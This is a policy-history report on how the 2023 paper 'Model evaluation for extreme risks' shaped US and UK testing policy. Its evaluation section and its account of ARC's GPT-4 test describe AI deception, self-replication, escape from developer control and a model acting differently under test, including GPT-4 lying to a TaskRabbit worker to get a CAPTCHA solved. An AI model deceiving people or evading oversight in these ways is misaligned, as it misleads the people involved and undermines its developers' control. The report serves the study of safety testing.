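# The influence of "Model evaluation for extreme risks" on government AI policy

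## What the paper proposed and how its influence can be judged

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, is a research paper on how to test general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for the ability and tendency to cause harm on a very large scale. The 21 authors argued that developers should base decisions about training, releasing and securing a model on the results of such tests, and that governments should consider building rules around them. Within a year, similar testing appeared in the policy of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The paper may be responsible for some of this, though some would probably have happened anyway.

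Shevlane and colleagues published the paper on 24 May 2023, and Shevlane (2023) presented it the next day on Google DeepMind's website in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*. Of the 21 authors, ten worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, which are competing AI companies. The rest came from universities and small policy and research organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, was already testing companies' models.

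### Two kinds of evaluation

Model evaluation is the empirical testing of a model's properties. By 2023 developers already tested models for racial and gender bias, falsehoods, toxic language and the copying of copyrighted text, but very few tests covered catastrophic risks. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to add such tests because models often acquire capabilities during training that their developers neither sought nor foresaw, so someone has to test for them.

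"Model evaluation for extreme risks" divided the new tests into two kinds. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause great harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, for instance by pursuing long-term goals that nobody gave it or by resisting shutdown. The paper's rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Releasing such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance from alignment evaluations that it behaves as intended.

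"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defined extreme risks as those that could cause damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable social and political disruption, such as a war between states. It set aside harms that arise mostly from how AI interacts with society at large, which are hard to assess by testing a single model, and harms from models that do important jobs badly, for which ordinary accuracy tests already existed. The paper focused on frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

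The list of dangerous capabilities has nine entries. The authors called it non-exhaustive and expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several of them.

| Capability | What a model with it could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find flaws in software or hardware, write code to exploit them, and avoid detection once inside a network |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, predict their effect on a person, and pass for human |
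| Persuasion and manipulation | Shift people's beliefs and talk them into acts they would otherwise refuse |
| Political strategy | Plan how an actor can gain and use political influence where many others compete for it |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons or help to build new ones, including biological weapons |
| Long-horizon planning | Make and adapt plans with many interdependent steps, in unfamiliar settings too |
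| AI development | Build new AI systems with dangerous capabilities, or greatly speed up people who do |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in use, and behave differently in each case |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its local environment, copy out its own code, earn money and rent computing power |

Alignment is harder to evaluate than dangerous capabilities. If a chatbot says it does not object to being shut down, that is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" therefore recommends testing models in a wide range of settings, including situations designed to tempt them, and studying their inner workings as well as their outputs.

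### From training run to release

Three groups run the tests in this scheme. The developer's own staff know the model best and have the deepest access. Outside researchers get access from the developer, usually through a remote interface. External auditors have the narrower task of judging whether the company should train or deploy the model. The results inform decisions about training, deployment, transparency (what the developer reports, and to whom) and security.

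Testing begins before the training run. A developer can check weaker models, from earlier runs or small experiments, for early signs of trouble and use them to try to forecast how the planned model will score. The forecast goes into a risk assessment that helps the developer decide whether to start training. During the run, researchers repeat the tests at regular intervals. Another round comes before deployment, and Shevlane and colleagues suggested that regulation or industry standards could set a minimum length for it, including the time that outsiders get with the model. Release would often be gradual, with wider access as evidence of safety builds up. Testing continues afterwards because users discover applications and prompting tricks that nobody anticipated, and developers update their models and connect them to new tools.

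Suppose a developer is halfway through a training run, and the unfinished model finds and exploits flaws in test software far more often than forecast. Under the workflow, the developer pauses the run and investigates where the skill came from. It might then change the training data or tasks, or train a smaller model. Training the model merely to score lower on the cyber test would make the test unreliable and might leave the skill in place. Meanwhile, security staff tighten control over the model's network access and its ability to run code. The developer tells other developers or a regulator that the model has crossed a danger threshold, without circulating the details. If the finished model still has the skill, the company can withhold it, or release it with limits on its uses and on the tools it can reach. The company might also need to test the model before its own programmers use it,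 since a coding assistant with this skill could plant subtle flaws in the code it writes. In what "Model evaluation for extreme risks" calls mature governance regimes, an auditor or regulator might have to approve the decision to continue.

### The four recommendations and the limits

The authors told developers to invest in research on these tests, write internal policies for acting on the results, give outsiders access and educate policymakers. That last item made the tutoring of governments part of the plan. To policymakers they were more tentative, and wrote of what governments "could" do:

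1. Track the development of dangerous capabilities, and progress in alignment, within frontier AI research and development. Governments could set up a formal process for reporting the results of extreme-risk evaluations.
2. Put money into safety testing by people outside the developers, and provide forums where developers, academics and officials can discuss the tests.
3. Mandate external audits for highly capable general-purpose systems, covering both the models and the developers' own risk assessments.
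4. Embed extreme-risk evaluations in the regulation of deployment, and make clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks.

These recommendations differ a good deal in how much they demand. A government can largely carry out the first two with staff, money and voluntary cooperation. The third and fourth need legal compulsion, and the fourth also attaches a consequence to a bad result. A policy under which companies test their models and report the scores, but may release the models whatever the results, would meet the first recommendation but not the fourth.

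Shevlane and colleagues accepted that a model could pass the tests and still be dangerous. Testers cannot list every route to disaster in advance, and a highly capable model might find routes they had not imagined. Some capabilities go unnoticed for a time. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could improve its performance significantly. Other capabilities emerge only at larger scale, which makes it harder to forecast from small models, the first step of the workflow. A model with enough situational awareness might behave well only while being tested. Risk also depends on the world around the model, including tools that appear after its release.

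The field of external evaluators and auditors was also under-developed in 2023, which was a problem for a scheme that included mandatory audits. Companies might also trust good results too much and release risky models. The authors concluded that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient. They also saw hazards in the testing itself. Attackers could learn from published results what is possible, and developers could train models to pass the tests, which the authors compared with the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

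### Four kinds of evidence

Citation is the strongest evidence that the paper influenced a policy. If an official document cites it beside a specific measure, someone who worked on the document knew the paper and thought it relevant to that measure. But officials may have cited it only to support a decision they had already made. A missing citation is weaker evidence that the paper had no influence, because statutes and executive orders seldom cite research. The background papers and reports around them are a better place to look for citations.

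Shared wording comes next as evidence of influence, if the wording is distinctive. Most of the paper's nine-item list of dangerous capabilities is not distinctive. In March 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's safety document for its new model, called for more research on evaluations of "situational awareness, persuasion, and long-horizon planning". All three are on the paper's list, published two months later. The vocabulary then spread through several channels at once. In July 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, held a roundtable with Google DeepMind, and CSET's report *Skating to Where the Puck is Going* contains a list of worrying capabilities much like the paper's. An official who had read only the CSET report could have written a policy text that looks as if it came from the paper. The paper's term "self-proliferation" is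 a better marker, because OpenAI and CSET both described roughly the same ability as replicating autonomously. A policy text that refers to autonomous replication is therefore weak evidence of this particular paper's influence.

Several of the paper's authors took part in the policy work after taking up government posts, which gave its ideas at least one possible route into policy. But they also brought the views they held before writing it, so the paper's influence is hard to separate from their own. Their employers also made recommendations to government directly. GovAI, where two of the authors worked, submitted its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* to the White House science office. The submission called for mandatory risk assessments that draw on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and for developers to engage external experts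 to scrutinise frontier models, which together make up a good part of what the paper proposed.

Timing is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence for influence, because a policy that came after the paper may have drawn on the same earlier sources as the paper did, and there were many.

### Earlier sources of the same ideas

Two of the paper's co-authors had proposed nearly two years earlier that governments measure AI themselves. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that public bodies test deployed systems, track progress in published research and use the data as an early warning of new risks. One of their examples was testing by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that more than a hundred face-recognition systems performed unequally across demographic groups. The 2023 paper's first recommendation cites this proposal,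 and its second cites Anthropic's call for a large investment in NIST.

Whittlestone and Clark's older proposal, posted on 28 August 2021, was narrower in one respect. They expected governments to study mainly what was commercially available and did not want them to seek privileged access to companies' internal work. Testing an unreleased model depends on such access. The idea that governments should track AI capabilities was therefore not new in 2023, but formal reporting of tests from inside the laboratories went beyond the 2021 proposal.

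People were also discussing the scheme itself before the paper was published. In their acknowledgements, Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants of two events in February 2023, an online discussion of the paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations. Jade Leung, a co-author at OpenAI, organised the workshop with Steven Adler and Anne le Roux. Attendees at either event could have passed on the ideas three months before the paper came out.

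By March 2023 ARC had run one such test, using early access to GPT-4 from OpenAI to find out whether the model could replicate itself and gather resources on its own. ARC placed the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate to copies of itself. It then tested whether this program, on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding the model's traces on the server. For another task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to get help solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

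ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating autonomously. The finding was preliminary because ARC could not train the model further for the task and did not have the final version OpenAI released. According to Shevlane and colleagues, ARC Evals ran the same evaluation on Claude before its wider release. Two leading companies had thus let outsiders test for one of the nine capabilities before deployment, and the paper cites this as early work of the kind it called for.

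The idea had also reached Congress. On 16 May 2023, eight days before the paper's publication, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified at a Senate hearing, where Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make. According to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman proposed a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities, safety standards in the form of "dangerous capability evaluations", and independent audits. One example he gave was testing whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", that is, copy itself and escape its developer's control. He wanted models to have to pass specific tests before deployment. His proposals cover most of the paper's third and fourth recommendations, and the licence goes beyond them. Two of Altman's employees co-wrote the paper, so his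 testimony may well draw on the same work, but it cannot be an effect of the paper's publication.

Such proposals also came from outside the authors' circle. At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who is not among the paper's 21 authors, asked for a safety review before widespread deployment, similar to the US drug regulator's. IBM's Christina Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI, and told the U.S. Senate that the EU's draft AI Act followed that approach. In May 2023 it was still unclear whether governments would test models or only regulate their uses, and OpenAI's chief executive had publicly argued for testing before the paper was published.

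## United States policy from the 2023 voluntary commitments to Executive Order 14110 and after

On 21 July 2023, eight weeks after the paper came out, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had voluntarily agreed to test new frontier models for a range of dangers before releasing them. The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2023) that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

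### The July 2023 commitments

The agreed text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, covers only generative models that are more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies committed to have both their own staff and independent experts red-team major releases of these models, which means acting as adversaries and trying to make a system fail or cause harm. They also committed to publish a report on each significant new model. The report would cover their safety evaluations, including those "in areas such as dangerous capabilities", as far as they could responsibly disclose the results.

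The companies that made the 2023 voluntary commitments agreed to give significant attention to five topics when red-teaming. Three of these topics correspond to entries on the list of nine dangerous capabilities in "Model evaluation for extreme risks".

| The paper's list, May 2023 | The White House list, July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Help with finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Weapons acquisition | Lower barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons |
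| Self-proliferation | Models making copies of themselves |
| Deception; persuasion and manipulation; political strategy; long-horizon planning; AI development; situational awareness | No counterpart |
| No counterpart | Use of tools, including control of physical systems |
| No counterpart | Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination |

All three matches have other possible sources. Shevlane and colleagues reported that OpenAI and its outside testers had examined GPT-4's skill in cyber operations and its ability to buy certain chemicals before the paper appeared. For the third match, the White House text uses "self-replicate", as Sam Altman had in the Senate in May, while the paper uses "self-proliferation". The phrase "dangerous capabilities" is no better evidence of the paper's influence, since Altman had used a version of it at the same hearing.

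The White House list differs from "Model evaluation for extreme risks" more than it overlaps with it. It omits six of the paper's nine capabilities, including deception and situational awareness, which matter most if a model might work against its own developer. The commitments also leave out the paper's alignment evaluations, though the companies promised research on the interpretability of AI decision-making.

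The White House text of the commitments cites no sources. Three of the signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, employed most of the paper's authors. The chief executives of those three companies and Microsoft had met the President and Vice President in May. Company staff could have brought the paper's ideas to the negotiations without any official having read the paper, which is at least as plausible as the paper itself having influenced the text.

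In September eight more companies signed up: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. In its announcement, the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said it was developing an executive order.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its rules on frontier models are in section 4 and depend on a new legal category, the dual-use foundation model. Most of the order concerned other matters, from jobs and civil rights to the government's own use of AI.

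Under the definition in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), such a model has learned from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and is applicable in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

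- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous capability. The paper's rule of thumb similarly classes a model by the harm it could do if misused.

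A developer cannot know for certain before training whether a model will have such capabilities, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) estimated that 10^26 operations would cost close to $100 million or more.

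The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose these rules under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government make demands of industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they protected the training and the weights against theft and tampering. They also had to report how the model performed in red-team tests based on guidance that NIST was to write. Until that guidance existed, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on four topics: biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These topics are close to the White House list from July without the societal risks, so this part of the order is more likely to be based on the July commitments than on the paper.

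The order thus turned a promise to publish into a legal duty to report to the government, which was the paper's first recommendation. But the reporting rules did not explicitly require companies to run the tests. They also had no equivalent of the fourth recommendation, that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed, so they did not stop a company from releasing a model that had scored alarmingly high on a test of bioweapons knowledge.

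Other parts of section 4 assigned work on testing to federal agencies. NIST had 270 days to write red-teaming guidelines for developers of dual-use foundation models and to start work on benchmarks for "evaluating and auditing AI capabilities" that could cause harm, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department had the same time to plan tools for testing whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, chemical, biological or infrastructure threats, and was to consult third-party evaluators as appropriate. These measures resemble the paper's second recommendation, investment in outside testing, although much of the work went to government bodies. The order did not adopt the third recommendation, compulsory audits, but it required NIST to develop guidance on auditing.

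### Who shaped the order

The order's definition closely resembles a passage in another paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Anderljung and 23 colleagues released in July 2023. It proposed safety standards for frontier models, reporting to regulators, and ways of enforcing the standards, possibly including licences. It also gave four examples of sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Three of them appear in the order's definition in the same sequence: helping non-experts make weapons, enabling offensive cyber operations, and escaping human control. The definition omits the fourth, personalised disinformation.

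The last example in the Federal Register text, "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", is almost identical to Anderljung and colleagues' phrase "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, though both texts could derive from an earlier draft or briefing.

The textual evidence suggests that any influence of May's "Model evaluation for extreme risks" on the order was indirect, through July's *Frontier AI Regulation*. Seven of the July paper's 24 authors had also worked on the May paper, and *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes its definition of the frontier and refers readers to it for a longer treatment of evaluations. But the phrase that the order shares with the July paper is absent from the May paper's list of capabilities, which has separate entries for deception and self-proliferation.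 The computing threshold does not come from the May paper either. "Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines frontier models loosely, by how capable they are and how much they differ from existing ones, and gives no figure for computing power.

Tantum Collins, who co-wrote the companion paper, handled AI at the White House's National Security Council under Biden and had earlier spent five years at Google DeepMind, according to his Penguin Random House biography. The biography does not give dates for the White House post or mention Executive Order 14110, so it is not evidence that he helped write the order.

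The reporting duty has a clearer precedent. Jason Matheny was chief executive of RAND, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April 2023, five weeks before the paper came out, he proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). The order later used the same law for much the same purpose.

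Two months later Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, told a House committee that the reporting threshold for training runs could be 10^26 operations, the figure used in Executive Order 14110. He also asked for risk assessments before training, and for safety evaluations and red-team tests before deployment. In September his colleague Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, went further and called for an independent assessment of each frontier model, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. It would include a risk assessment before training, tests at regular intervals during training, and a rigorous review before deployment. Models that failed could be held back until the problems were solved.

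Alstott's scheme closely resembles the paper's workflow, including the tests at regular intervals. He may well have known the paper, but he did not cite it and presented his testimony as building on Matheny's. The order contains reporting rules much like those RAND had proposed, but it left out Alstott's testing scheme, with its independent assessment and power to hold a model back.

Beyond giving testimony, RAND helped draft the executive order, though accounts differ on how much it wrote. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff, including a senior information scientist (the post Alstott held), had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting days before Biden signed the order, and a RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions.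 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, relayed both accounts in a 2024 letter to Matheny.

Cruz was hostile to the order and accused RAND of having supported censorship, so his claims need checking. He wrote that the order captured all six of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony, but it did not fully capture one of them, the independent assessment. According to the Senate Commerce Committee letter, Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. People this close to the frontier companies had probably come across the paper's arguments, but the letter does not mention the paper.

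Others also contributed to the order. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden's science advisory council and his cabinet had each discussed AI at two meetings, and that his final review of the order with aides lasted 70 minutes instead of the planned 30. The Blaze, citing NBC News, reported that Barack Obama had also advised the White House on the order. Of these contributors, RAND has the best-documented connection to the testing provisions, and its proposal for mandatory reporting predated the paper.

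### The AI Safety Institute and Christiano

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST to do much of the technical work. According to Fortune (2026), Congress initially provided up to $10 million for the institute, when budget constraints had left NIST short of staff in key technology areas and many of its buildings below an acceptable standard.

Paul Christiano, one of the paper's 21 authors, became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. He had founded ARC, whose evaluations team had tested GPT-4 for self-replication. His appointment is the most direct personal link between the paper and US policy, but it came six months after Biden signed the order, so it cannot explain the order's contents. It could have affected how the institute tested models, though his experience of running such tests would have been at least as useful to him in that work as the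 paper.

Critics of the administration paid more attention to the network of people than to any publication. An opinion piece in The Federalist (2024), a conservative magazine, described a "pipeline" into government for effective altruists, a movement whose members often worry about AI catastrophe, and gave Christiano as an example. The piece is polemical, and is evidence of the political reaction to his move rather than of what he did in office.

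In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. It ran some of its tests jointly with its British counterpart. Outsiders had tested unreleased models before, but these agreements gave a government body a standing arrangement to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers. They also fell short of the audits in the third recommendation of "Model evaluation for extreme risks", because companies took part by choice.

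The institute also issued draft guidance, NIST AI 800-1, on managing the risk that people misuse dual-use foundation models. By 30 October 2024, federal agencies had completed on schedule every action the order set for its first year, more than a hundred in total, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

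### Revocation and the return of testing

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office (Fortune, 2025). A second order that week required officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation ended the order's requirement that companies report their test results to the federal government. That requirement, the part of US policy closest to the paper's first recommendation, had lasted less than 15 months.

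Government testing continued after the order ended. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Fortune. Congress approved $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement in January 2026, and up to $10 million to expand the centre. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still considered CAISI underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

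By then the administration had a more urgent reason to test models. Anthropic had decided to restrict Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities, to a small group of trusted partners such as banks and large technology companies. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Classified benchmarks of cyber capabilities determine which models the process covers.

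Those benchmarks are what the paper calls a dangerous capability evaluation, run by the government and covering one of the nine capabilities the paper lists. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warned that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

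The 2026 order draws more obviously on Biden's 2023 order than on the paper. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that it rehashed proposals from the 2023 order, bipartisan bills and three years of intelligence legislation, as Privacy Daily's *June EO a ‘Continuation’ of White House Approach to AI, Lawyer Says* (2026) reported. The Congressional Research Service also found some of the new order's tasks similar to those in the 2023 order. Any effect the paper had on the 2026 policy probably came through these earlier measures, where its contribution is already hard to isolate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the new order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

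People soon disagreed about whether the arrangement amounts to licensing. David Sacks, whom Trump had made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, wrote that the order "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. The think tank CSIS also portrayed the order as undemanding in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*.

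In practice, the arrangement soon looked less voluntary than the order's text. The section on frontier models, reproduced by CNAS (2026), gives the lead to the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and only a consulting role to the Commerce Department. Commerce still claimed wide authority over access to AI models, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare recounted these events in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* and concluded that a licensing system exists in practice.

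Lawfare's description fits the government's behaviour better, although Sacks was right about the text of the order. A developer that has watched the government take a rival's best models off the market has a strong reason to submit its own for review, whatever the order calls the process. The withdrawal is also the closest the United States has come to following the paper's fourth recommendation, since officials blocked access to models with a dangerous capability. But they used export controls, without a published standard setting out in advance which test results would bar a release. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework.

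In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. The law fulfils the main part of the paper's third recommendation, but it came three years after the paper, when audits had many other advocates.

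## The United Kingdom, the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

The British government cited "Model evaluation for extreme risks" directly, while the American voluntary commitments and Executive Order 14110 did not. The citation is in *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the government wrote in October 2023 for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

Footnote 125, one of more than 270, cites the section of "Model evaluation for extreme risks" on limitations and hazards. It supports a sentence about behavioural evaluations, in which testers give a model chosen inputs and observe its responses. Officials warned that frontier systems are likely to fail in new ways during deployment, "as they encounter novel situations not covered by previous evaluations".

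The citation is good evidence that the drafters knew the work of Shevlane and colleagues, but they used it for a caveat and not for any of the four recommendations. They wrote that government had little capacity for external assurance of models, which is close to the second and third recommendations. For that point they cited a 2021 roadmap by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body.

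The discussion paper also carries a disclaimer that it "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government). Two of Shevlane's 20 co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, sat on the discussion paper's eight-member review panel. Shevlane and colleagues thanked a third reviewer, William Isaac, for comments and discussions. According to the UK government, the panel only commented on the text and did not necessarily share its views. A reviewer might have suggested the footnote, or the drafters might have found "Model evaluation for extreme risks" themselves.

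### Shared wording in "Emerging processes"

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* contains much more of the paper's scheme. The government published it on 27 October 2023, five days before the summit, as a menu of safety practices for a very small number of leading companies. Its chapter on model evaluations resembles the paper in wording and content.

| Subject | "Model evaluation for extreme risks" | "Emerging processes" |
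|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing | "making responsible decisions about model training, deployment, and security" | "inform better decisions about training, securing, and deploying them" |
| Behaviour, as distinct from ability | "the propensity to harmfully apply its capabilities" | "propensities to apply their capabilities" in ways that neither users nor developers want |
| Tests before training | "study weaker models that might provide early warning signs" | "evaluate predecessor or analogous models" |

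The order of the tests is harder to attribute to coincidence than any one of these matches. The government's scheme calls for tests of earlier models, then tests at checkpoints during training, then checks before and after release. The government also advised companies to give outside evaluators enough time and to begin with small or reversible deployments. Shevlane and colleagues had set out all of these steps in a single paper five months earlier.

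Some of the government's language came from elsewhere. It used ARC Evals' phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model copying itself to other computers, which the paper calls "self-proliferation". Officials also classed this ability under "controllability", their word for alignment, while the paper lists it as a dangerous capability.

The government added tests for societal harms such as bias and discrimination, which the paper had left to existing evaluations. It was also more specific than the paper about what outside evaluators need. It said they should be able to fine-tune a model (train it further), because anyone with a leaked or openly released copy could do the same. It said they should also get versions without safety measures, and families of related models that show how capabilities change with scale.

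The UK government wrote that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", so the document adopts the paper's testing schedule but not its call for mandatory audits or for rules against deploying dangerous models. None of the document's seven footnotes cites the paper, but one cites *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 companion paper whose wording also resembles that of the American order. Officials also described model evaluation as one of six practices that many companies had already accepted in the White House commitments that July.

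The paper probably influenced this chapter, whose wording is closer to the paper's than that of any of the American texts. The influence may have come through the paper's 21 authors, four of whom worked at ARC, GovAI or the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The government thanked these three organisations for contributions such as comments on drafts and suggested practices.

### The Taskforce and the critics

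The same people had been advising the government for some months. In April 2023, a month before the paper came out, ministers announced a taskforce on foundation models that would cover adoption of the technology as well as safety. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its mission was to build a research team inside government that could evaluate risks at the frontier of AI. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or companies would be "marking their own homework".

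In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named two of the paper's co-authors, Bengio and Christiano, as advisers. A third, Divya Siddarth, was to join on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project to help develop social evaluations. The Taskforce also partnered with ARC Evals and a RAND team that included Jeff Alstott, who would present his own testing scheme to the US Senate later that month. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had already promised the Taskforce deep access to their models.

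Jess Whittlestone, another co-author, worked on the question from outside government, at the think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. On 12 September 2023 the centre and RAND Europe held an online workshop to inform UK policy before the summit. The participants were more cautious about compulsory testing than "Model evaluation for extreme risks" had been. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reported that they saw red teaming as one tool among several and "not a governance mechanism in itself". They thought it was poor at finding unknown risks, and wanted any legal mandate to cover risk management as a whole rather than one method.

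Jade Leung, a co-author of the paper, had the most lasting role. She moved from OpenAI to the British government, and by May 2024 she was chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), according to the institute. AISI, the Taskforce's successor, tests models for the capabilities the paper lists.

Critics thought this circle was too narrow. Politico reported in September 2023 that people linked to effective altruism had helped turn the government's attention towards existential risk. Shortly before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and academics complained in an open letter that it focused on remote dangers and excluded the workers and communities that AI already affected.

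The government's documents partly counter this criticism. The discussion paper covers bias, job losses and misinformation at length, acknowledges that some experts think the risks are overstated, and cites an article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two prominent critics of talk about human extinction. Its reviewers included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist sceptical of many claims about AI. The Taskforce's board also included intelligence officials and a family doctor. But the criticism of who designed the tests for extreme risks had some basis, because several of the advisers and partners had written "Model evaluation for extreme risks" or worked with people who had.

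### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. It placed a strong responsibility for safety on developers of frontier AI, including through safety testing and evaluations. The next day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that governments should have a role in testing new models for risks to national security, safety and society, both before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding.

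Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The summit also commissioned a scientific review of AI risks, led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI.

The Bletchley summit put the paper's second recommendation, publicly funded outside testing, into practice within six months of publication. Such testing would probably have happened in some form without the paper, because ministers had already set up the Taskforce and obtained the promises of access. The paper is more likely to have influenced the content of the tests than the decision to hold them.

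### How the institute tests models

AISI focuses on systems likely to match or surpass the best general-purpose models available. Some of its tests are sets of questions marked by software. In others, a model writes a full laboratory protocol or acts as an agent that tries to break into a simulated computer network step by step. Specialists also try to defeat a model's safeguards, and in "uplift" studies researchers compare people who have a model's help with people who have only the internet.

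By December 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the combined results without naming models or companies.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50%, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
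| Eleven tasks related to self-replication | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below PhD-level experts, 2022 | About 60% above them, 2025 |

The self-replication tests derive from ARC's experiment with GPT-4. They break self-replication into steps, such as passing an identity check at a bank or buying computing power. Models did best at the early steps but struggled to copy themselves to new machines and stay there. AISI therefore thought the models unlikely to succeed in the real world at that time, despite the high scores.

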